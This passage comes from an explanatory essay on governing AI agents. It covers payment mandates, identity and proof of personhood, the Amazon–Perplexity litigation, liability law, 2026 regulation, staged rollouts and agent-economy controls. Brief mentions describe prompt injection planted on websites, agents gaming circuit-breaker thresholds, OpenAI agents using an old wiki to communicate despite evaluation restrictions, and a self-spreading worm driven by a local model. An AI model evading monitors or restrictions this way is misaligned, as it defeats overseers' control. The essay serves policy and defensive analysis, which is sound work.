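Agent IDs can also help attackers. If the activity records attached to them leaked, criminals could see which agents handle valuable accounts and which websites those agents visit, and plant instructions on those sites for the agents to read.

### Permission to pay

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) points out that a person who clicks "Buy" normally provides evidence both of who they are and that they want the purchase. An agent's purchase needs separate evidence for each, and the paper proposes a way to provide it.

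Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps shops identify agents. An approved agent signs its requests cryptographically, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from an agent Visa has approved, but not that the agent understood what its owner wanted. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within the permissions the cardholder set. The bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card.

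Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, also records what the owner approved. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, describes how it works when the owner isn't there to confirm the purchase:

1. The owner approves an "open mandate", which sets limits and names the agent's cryptographic key.
2. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase, which refers back to the open one.
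3. The companies that process the purchase check that the right key signed it and that it is within the limits.
4. The order and the payment both carry the same code, computed from the details of the checkout, so that nobody can attach the payment to a different order.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that mandates also expire. But a verifier that cannot check the owner's credential has to trust the agent company's claim that the owner gave permission.

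All three $140 pump orders could pass these checks if the mandate allows $150 per order, even though the owner wanted only one pump. *Beyond the Mandate* states that the protocol's checks do not depend on the encoded limits matching what the user meant. A total limit of $150 would have blocked the second and third orders. The first would still have gone through, because a signature can't show that the agent had a good reason to choose that seller.

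### Calling a halt

Revoking a credential means cancelling it before it expires. This works only if whoever accepts the credential checks for cancellations. Suppose an agent can place one order a minute and a shop checks only the credential's signature and expiry time. If the owner revokes the credential ten minutes before it expires, the agent could still place about ten more orders, or 1,440 if the credential had a day left.

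Reporting the problem promptly can also matter legally. Under US rules on debit payments, if an account owner gives another person access, the bank may treat that person's payments as authorised until the owner tells it otherwise. It is unsettled whether that rule covers an AI agent, which is not a person.

Revoking an agent's access to payment doesn't stop it from sending emails or booking repairs. The agent company can shut down the running copy, but it also has to find any helpers that copy created. The model provider can suspend the account, though a determined operator may switch to another provider. None of these steps reverses an order a seller has already accepted.

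Chan and colleagues suggest that websites give agents a separate entrance. If harmful instructions were spreading between agents, a site could close that entrance while people kept shopping. Closing it would not stop agents that used the human entrance, so sites would need to attract agents to the separate one with faster service or higher request limits.

### One person behind 500 customers

Giving every agent an ID doesn't prevent a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many users. An attacker who fills a repair firm's calendar with bookings from 500 fake customers can also get 500 IDs. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

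Proof of personhood is meant to show that a different human being stands behind each account, ideally without revealing who. An issuer checks a person once, perhaps in person or with an identity document, and gives them a single credential. The person's device uses it to create a different code for each website. The code stays the same each time the person uses a site, so the site can limit what each person does. Because the codes differ between sites, the sites can't compare them to track the person.

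If the repair marketplace allowed each person two open bookings, the attacker would need 250 people's credentials. Renting them at $20 each would cost $5,000, which might deter a petty rival but not someone running a large fraud. A credential also wouldn't prove that its holder approved a particular booking, or even knew about it.

Privacy is as serious an objection here as it is for political speech, because someone could steal or demand the issuer's records even if websites never see a name. Chan and colleagues conclude that linking agents to identities may not suit every use. Biometric systems raise further concerns, and in March 2024 the Spanish data-protection authority ordered Worldcoin, now called World, to stop collecting iris scans in Spain.

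Any proof-of-personhood check will also exclude some real people. If it wrongly refused 1% of a public service's 10 million users, it would lock out 100,000 people. I therefore think it is reasonable to require proof of personhood to book scarce appointments, if there is another way to book, but not to read a website or publish an opinion.

### Why would a dishonest agent identify itself?

Voluntary identification can help even though dishonest agents have no reason to identify themselves, because it makes honest agents easier to recognise. Suppose 1,000 agents visit an agent-only marketplace and ten of them are malicious. If 90% of the honest agents identify themselves and none of the malicious ones do, 99 honest and ten malicious agents remain unidentified. Malicious agents make up about 9% of that group, compared with 1% of all agents, so it becomes worthwhile to inspect the group closely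 or limit what it can do.

This fails if people use the same entrance and the site can't tell them from agents. If 10,000 people also visited, the ten malicious agents would be only 0.1% of the unidentified visitors. Voluntary identification is therefore most useful on sites that can recognise agents in some other way, or that have an entrance for agents only.

Honest operators also need a reason to take part. Card networks can offer one, since shops may be more willing to accept payments from approved agents, but shops that can recognise agents can also refuse them all.

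### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity not to use the assistant in its store, and sued in November 2025. Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to have the assistant identify itself. Browsers send websites a short line of text called a user-agent string, and Amazon could have blocked the assistant if that string had identified it.

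Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected.

The appeals court threw out that order on 4 August. The federal law applies to "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and Smith wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" for this purpose. On the facts before the court, the user, not Perplexity, gained access to Amazon's computers with the tool's help. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

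The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so the court assessed only Amazon's chances of winning. The court said that new facts about Perplexity's control over the assistant might change its conclusion. It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for harm the assistant causes, and it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that in September the same court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity.

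Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Muse's users saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violated the conditions those users had accepted as Amazon customers. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords. No court seems to have ruled on the contract claims by early December 2026.

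A shop may reasonably want to know which software is using its customers' accounts, although the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. But Amazon sells AI agents too, and a right to block every rival agent could leave customers with only the shop's own. If identification always leads to a block, developers won't identify their agents, and the shop will know less about its visitors. A fairer rule might let shops require identification but bar them from refusing an agent merely because a competitor made it.

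### Who pays for the pumps?

Who pays when the assistant makes a mistake depends on several older areas of law, none of them written for language models. Calling the assistant a tool doesn't settle the question.

**Contract law** often binds the owner to what an agent agrees to. Nearly every US state has adopted a 1999 model law under which programs can make a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. The owner therefore can't cancel an order just because an agent placed it, though the pump seller's fraud would be a good reason to cancel.

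Singapore's highest court ruled on trades between programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's trading platform led other customers' accounts to buy a cryptocurrency from B2C2's program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the software. That made sense for a program with fixed rules, but a language-model agent may make offers that no developer foresaw.

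**Agency law** covers people and companies that act for others. The person or company they act for, called the principal, is generally bound by what the agent had, or reasonably appeared to have, permission to do. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe duties or pay damages, but the company that supplies it can. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal judge let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim on the theory that Workday, whose software screened applications, was acting as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

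**Negligence** requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A Canadian small-claims tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

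The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt had dealt directly with the company that deployed the chatbot. The pump case has more possible defendants. The agent company may have been careless in setting no limit on total spending, and the company running the catalogue may have been careless in leaving its entries open to attack. The owner would need both companies' logs to prove this. Since January 2026, Californian law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

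**Product law** can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. An EU directive extends this to software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. The owner couldn't use it to recover the $420, but might have a claim if a defect in the agent led to a flooded kitchen.

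When an agent overspends, I think the company that provides it should usually bear the loss, because it can add a spending limit for every customer at once. Its terms of service may put the loss on the customer instead. If 10,000 customers each lost $420, the total would be $4.2 million, but few would sue alone over $420, so bank refunds, group lawsuits and regulators would matter more than individual claims.

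Liability works worst when every agent behaves reasonably. For example, many agents might each briefly reserve several repair slots, together leaving none for later customers. Removing any one agent would hardly change the result, so a customer would struggle to prove that a particular owner or developer caused the loss.

### Which rules apply in December 2026?

The **EU AI Act** is binding and covers agents, although it doesn't mention them by name. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty covers only dealings with people, so Muse doesn't have to identify itself to Amazon's website or to another agent. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the Act also requires automatic logs and a way for a person to stop the system. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but in November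 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. Buying a pump would not normally count as high-risk.

Singapore published a **framework for agentic AI** in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, make people accountable for them, add technical controls and tell users what they are responsible for. The cybersecurity agencies of the **Five Eyes** countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have issued joint guidance that recommends narrow permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. Both documents are voluntary.

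The US Congress does not seem to have passed a law specifically on agents, so state laws on contracts and liability matter most. The federal standards agency, NIST, began work in 2026 on voluntary standards for agents, including how they identify themselves. China requires labels on AI-generated content and requires many online services to verify their users' real identities. The identity checks could help the authorities trace an account, but they don't show which of the account's actions an agent took.

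| Measure | Binding? | Does it address agents from different owners? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in stages | Not specifically |
| EU product liability directive | Yes, through national laws | Not specifically |
| Singapore's framework | No | Discusses the risks, but sets no shared rules |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Discusses the risks, but sets no shared rules |
| US state contract laws | Yes | Yes, but only on whether they have made a contract |
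| California's law on the autonomy defence | Yes | Not specifically |
| NIST's agent standards | No | Yes, through standards still in development |
| China's labelling and identity rules | Yes | Not specifically |

A contract law from 1999 is therefore the binding rule in this table that deals most directly with agents from different owners. It helps decide whether two agents made a deal, but not who should act when thousands of them cause a problem together. Competition and financial rules cover some group behaviour, but only in their own fields.

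In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva wrote that no framework required or enabled AI developers to test how their agents interact with other developers' agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo announced in September 2026, calls for such tests, as well as standard agent IDs, incident reporting and automatic containment. It also suggests using liability and insurance to encourage better behaviour.

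Large marketplaces may be the most practical place to start tracing and stopping agents, because they can see all the agents that trade there and can already suspend accounts. A law could require them to check agents' IDs, keep logs for a fixed period and give wrongly suspended users a quick appeal. Such a law would do nothing about agents that meet on the open internet, where Reid and colleagues find no central authority to enforce such a rule.

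## How should agents be released in large numbers?

Companies should usually release agents to a small share of users first, and widen the release only if the results are acceptable. This catches many of the faults that an agent has by itself, but it can miss faults that appear only when most participants in a market are agents. Finding those requires simulating a market full of agents or letting agents fill a small real one. Spending limits, automatic stops and monitoring can reduce the damage from any faults that remain. Researchers have tested most of these controls only in simulation, if at all.

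### A 1% release

Suppose a company wants to give agents to a million people. Each agent does ten tasks a day and makes one harmful mistake per 10,000 tasks. A full release would produce about 1,000 harmful mistakes a day, while a release to a random 1% of users would produce about 10. If engineers need three days to find and fix the cause, the totals would be about 3,000 and 30.

The small release can still reveal a large increase. With an average of 10 a day, the count would usually fall between about 4 and 16 by chance, so an update that raised the average to 30 would stand out at once. An increase to 12 would take weeks to confirm. The company should decide in advance what count will stop the rollout, because it will later be tempted to explain away a bad week.

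Very rare faults will probably go undetected in a limited release. If agents handle ten million tasks a day at full release, a fault that occurs once in ten million tasks would happen about once a day. A week at 1% of that volume covers only 700,000 tasks, which gives about a 7% chance of seeing the fault.

An average success rate also doesn't show which users an agent fails. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks might fail every user occasionally or fail the same tenth of users every time. A paper by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others suggests that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

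Staging also delays the benefits of a release. If the agent saves each user ten minutes a day, 990,000 people who wait a week for it lose about 1.2 million hours in total. If the new version repairs a security flaw, everyone still waiting for it remains exposed.

### Faults that need a crowd

In the earlier example, 100 households share 150 repair slots. Each agent temporarily reserves three slots, while a household without an agent reserves only one. With one agent, the households hold at most 102 slots, and with ten agents they hold 120. Both stages look faultless. With more than 25 agents, the households try to reserve more than 150 slots, and some find nothing available. A company that went from 10% to 50% because the first two stages went well could cause a shortage within hours.

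Self-driving cars have had a similar problem. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on AI progress, reports that Waymo's cars once kept honking at each other at night because so many had gathered in the same parking lot. A trial with one car per lot would not have revealed this.

The company also controls only its own share of the market. If five companies each release agents to a different 10% of households, half of all households will have agents. Each company will still believe it is at an early stage, because only the marketplace operator can see the total.

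### Random users or one whole city?

A company that serves 100 cities of equal size wants to release agents to 1% of its users. It can choose 1% of the users in each city, or give agents to everybody in one city. Either way, 10,000 agents make about 10 individual mistakes a day.

Choosing at random who gets an agent makes it easy to compare people who have one with similar people who don't. But the comparison is misleading if one group gains at the other's expense. Suppose agents get their users earlier repairs by taking appointments that other households would have had. The trial would show a benefit that disappears once everyone has an agent.

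Releasing agents across a whole city would reveal both the shortage and the lack of any overall benefit. But a single city provides only one observation, and a heatwave that breaks refrigerators could cause the same shortage. A better trial would randomly assign several cities to have agents in 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of households, which could show roughly what level of adoption causes problems. The risk would be concentrated on the residents of these cities, including those who never wanted an agent, so they would need another way to book, such as by telephone.

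This design suits services with local markets, such as repairs and taxis, but not share trading or social networks, where agents in one city affect people everywhere. No company seems to have published a trial of this kind with language-model agents. The closest proposal is in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. It suggests supervised pilots in self-contained systems, such as a university campus's energy grid or a farming district's water supply.

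### Staging and splitting a fleet

Staging the release is especially valuable when all the agents share a model, because one bad update can affect every copy. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, analyze this problem for what they call a fleet of agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026).

In one of their examples, a shared shock, such as a faulty model update, has a 3% chance of occurring in any period. An exposed agent then has a 50% chance of doing something harmful and irreversible, compared with 1% at other times. Nagaraj and Lee measure average harm in the worst 5% of periods. The shock periods all fall within that 5% and make up three-fifths of it. If g is the share of agents exposed to the shock, then in a very large fleet:

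Share of agents doing harm in the worst periods = 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.6 × g

With every agent exposed, the result is 30.4%, and adding agents does not reduce it. It falls to 1.3% if a staged rollout has exposed only 1% of the fleet. In the formula, removing an agent's ability to take the harmful action, for instance by withdrawing its permission to delete a database, works just as well as limiting exposure. Halving the extra risk has the same effect as halving g.

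This protection ends when the stage ends. If an attacker plants code that activates a month later, after the rollout is complete, g returns to 1. A company would therefore need to stage every update and might keep some agents on an older version for longer.

Splitting the fleet into isolated groups reduces one danger quickly and another slowly. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of an infection that starts with one agent and would reach 80% of a connected fleet. Two isolated groups limit it to 40% of the fleet, and sixteen limit it to 5%.

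Splitting agents into groups brings slow gains when the agents copy one another more in bad conditions. Such agents can all go wrong together even if each runs a different model. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much worse the worst periods are than the average. In their units, the gap is about 0.12 for a single group, 0.023 for 16 groups and 0.011 for 64. Once there are many groups, halving the gap takes roughly four times as many. Splitting helps only if the groups come under stress at different times, so it would achieve nothing in a market-wide panic, when they would all be under stress at once.

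These results depend on strong assumptions:

- **The numbers are illustrative.** Nagaraj and Lee did not estimate them from real deployments, and say that doing so is the main unsolved problem.
- **Agents copy one another more under stress.** Nobody has tested this. In an experiment they cite, language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people, so ordinary copying may be fairly weak.
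- **The infection starts in one place.** An attacker who infects one agent in every group could still reach 80% of the fleet.
- **The groups are fully separate.** Cutting network connections isn't enough if agents can still persuade one another by message. In one example, each infected agent infects 0.8 others through technical connections, which is too few for a large outbreak. Persuasion adds another 0.4, and the infection reaches 31% of the fleet.
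- **Later review can't prevent irreversible harm.** The finding that such review doesn't help follows directly from this assumption. A check that held the action until someone approved it would count as prevention.

### Controls before and after release

Reid and colleagues conclude that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on how much governance the interacting agents share. The table applies this conclusion to six controls.

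| Control | Who can apply it | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation before release | Developers, marketplaces, regulators | Reveals group failures in artificial markets, with few checks against real ones | Computing time and possible false confidence |
| Spending and rate limits | Agent companies, banks, marketplaces | A cap on total trading reduced losses in Kohli's simulation | Delays to legitimate work |
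| Circuit breakers for agents | Agent companies for their own agents, marketplaces for everyone's | Automatic halts prevented crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation | False alarms and half-finished tasks |
| Reversible actions | Sellers, banks, marketplaces | Familiar from refunds and software rollbacks, with little testing on agents | Delay and speculative bookings |
| Separate groups | Marketplaces, and companies within their own networks | Cutting a network connection stopped a transfer in Wu and colleagues' test | Lost trade between groups |
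| Population-level monitoring | Marketplaces, model providers, regulators with access to data | An index of agents' combined trades helped to predict losses in Kohli's simulation | Privacy risks and a central store of sensitive data |

Simulation can be cheap. At four cents a task, running 1,000 agents that each do ten tasks a day for 30 days would cost $12,000 and be enough to reveal the shortage of repair slots. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes much larger simulated economies, in which officials could try out a tax or a market rule and see how simulated households, firms and banks adapt. The result depends on how realistically those participants behave. If the designer assumes that each agent reserves one slot, the simulation will show no shortage. Developers should therefore check that a simulation can reproduce a market they have observed before they rely on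 it for one that doesn't exist yet.

**Limits on each agent** don't limit the total. A million agents limited to $150 a day each can still spend $150 million a day together. A marketplace can add a limit for the whole group or charge for each action. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the second Google DeepMind proposal, includes small taxes on dealings between agents. At one cent per request, a household would pay 50 cents to ask 50 firms for quotes, while someone sending 100,000 requests to probe for weaknesses would pay $1,000.

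**Circuit breakers** for agents can act in steps, unlike a market-wide trading halt. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests first slowing down particular agents or one part of a market, and pausing all non-essential activity only if that fails. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of computing power. If the breaker wrongly stopped one agent in 10,000 each day, 100 of the million users would lose their agent. Some of those agents might have cancelled one hotel but not yet booked another, so the software needs a safe way to resume. Agents might learn to stay just below a fixed trigger, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend triggers that change and remain secret, though this makes it harder for honest companies to design their agents to avoid false alarms.

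Making agents' actions reversible helps only if people notice mistakes in time. Free cancellation also lets agents reserve repair slots they don't need. A small charge for holding a slot would discourage this and still let a household undo a mistake cheaply.

**Population-level monitoring** can detect the shortage developing even though no agent breaks a rule. The marketplace would see reserved slots per completed repair rise from one towards three, and it needs only totals to see this, not private messages. When agents book across several marketplaces, however, nobody has the combined totals.

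Public incident reports could fill part of that gap. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that also covers agents and open models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that a publicly available model running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. A company that monitors only the models it hosts would have no logs of such a worm.

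### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving agents markets of their own. Tomašev and colleagues consider whether an agent economy arises by design or by accident, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a vast, accidental and highly permeable one unless somebody intervenes. At the extreme, such an economy consists of agents trading in the existing economy, as Muse's users already let them do.

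A market designed for AI agents could use its own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. If prices collapsed inside the market, the damage would be less likely to spread to the wider economy. The two can't be completely separated, because people would use the agents to get real goods and services, such as a washing machine repair.

The paper also proposes auctions in which everyone's agent starts with the same number of credits. Suppose two households have 100 credits each and want the same Thursday slot. One has a leak and is willing to bid 40, while the other could wait until Friday and stops at 10. The first household wins for just over 10 credits, and the second keeps its 100 for something it needs more. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test of fairness for such auctions is that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits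 to their own.

Equal credits remove the advantage of having more money, but not the advantage of having a better agent. Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable agents may bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need separate arrangements. The market would also need to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Otherwise, someone who registered 500 fake households would start with 50,000 credits.

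*Distributional AGI Safety* adds a more speculative reason for such markets. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. The paper argues that a network of specialised agents might reach this level before any single agent does, perhaps without anyone noticing at first. It proposes four layers of protection: rules built into the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring with human oversight, and outside controls such as law and insurance.

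Layers work best if they fail independently. If each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 gets past all four. But suppose 2% of dangerous actions exploit a weakness that all the layers share, perhaps because each relies on the same model to check whether an action is safe. Then at least 1 in 50 gets through, 200 times as many. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the layers' failures being largely uncorrelated. They present their framework as a plan for a future network of agents, and many of the framework's parts don't exist yet.

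### Would the boundary hold under competition?

No single company can decide how separate the agent economy is from the human one. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats separating the two as a collective action problem, in which everyone might benefit from a boundary but each participant gains by ignoring it.

Suppose an unchecked agent does a task for 20 cents and causes an average of 10 cents of harm, of which its owner bears only one cent. A checked agent does the same task for 25 cents and causes no harm. The unchecked agent costs more in total, 30 cents against 25, but its owner pays only 21 cents. Most owners would therefore choose the unchecked agent. A fee of more than four cents on each unchecked task would reverse that choice.

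*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes charges of this kind, along with safety certificates that let careful agents charge higher prices. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which builds on it, warns that a certification scheme could accidentally penalise the companies that comply. That would happen here if certified agents paid for the checks while uncertified ones traded alongside them without paying.

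An operator can enforce a fee only if agents need something it controls. A card network can refuse payments from uncertified agents, and a large shop can exclude them, as Amazon has already done with Muse. An agent that can find another shop and another way to pay can avoid the fee.

Boundaries can also fail without competition. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old wiki website to communicate during an evaluation, despite restrictions. OpenAI controlled that whole evaluation, whereas an agent market would have many more connections to the outside. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem: the market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every connection that lets it do so is also a way out of the market.

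Boundaries therefore seem achievable around one marketplace, payment system or regulated industry, but probably not around the whole agent economy unless governments impose similar rules on all the large platforms. Whoever ran the central registry and the emergency stop would also gain great power, and *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful interests, or even the agents themselves, could capture that power.

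### Recall, expand or wait?

The AI critic Gary Marcus wants companies to withdraw many agents now. In September 2026, he called first for a pause on OpenAI (*Pause OpenAI, now*) and then for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). By October, after further incidents at Anthropic, he was calling on companies to recall open-ended agents with internet access until they can fix them, as carmakers do with cars that have defective brakes (*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*).

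The case for a recall is strongest where one fault can affect millions of copies and the harm is irreversible, because waiting for proof means letting the damage happen. Recalling agents would be easier than recalling cars in one way, since a company can switch off every agent it hosts without finding the owners. But it couldn't switch off an OpenClaw agent that runs an open model on somebody's own computer.

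A recall of consumer products would not have stopped many of the best-documented incidents, because they happened during companies' internal tests. Marcus acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face came from a training exercise with some safeguards off, and that good security practices could probably have prevented it. Prompt injection, unlike defective brakes, may never be completely repaired, so a recall "until fixed" could also be permanent unless a regulator set a standard that agents could meet.

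Narayanan and Kapoor expect the ordinary difficulty of adopting new technology to do much to slow the rollout. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but slowly. They argue, in a passage that the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions". In their 2026 essay on the recent incidents, they look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, so they don't simply dismiss the danger.

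Companies have been cautious with customer-facing agents, which partly supports the view that ordinary caution will limit large-scale releases. But consumers have adopted agents such as Muse much faster. People are also least cautious when the burden falls on others, as it did on curl's overworked maintainers.

Controlled expansion is closest to what *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends, which is limited, gradual rollouts that proceed only with the support of those affected. The main weakness of controlled expansion is that it needs someone with the authority to stop the next stage. A company under pressure from rivals may widen its release on weak evidence, and no single company can control how fast the whole agent population grows.

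Regulators and marketplaces could set the pace of release according to what an agent can do. An agent that only searches and summarises can spread as fast as people adopt it, with a cap on how many requests it sends. One that makes bookings or spends small, refundable sums should be released in stages, including a trial in which most participants are agents. Agents that can make large irreversible payments or change critical systems without approval should wait until their developers can show that hard limits outside the model work. If such agents are already on the market, revoking their permission to take those actions without approval would remove most of the danger and leave the rest of the product in use.
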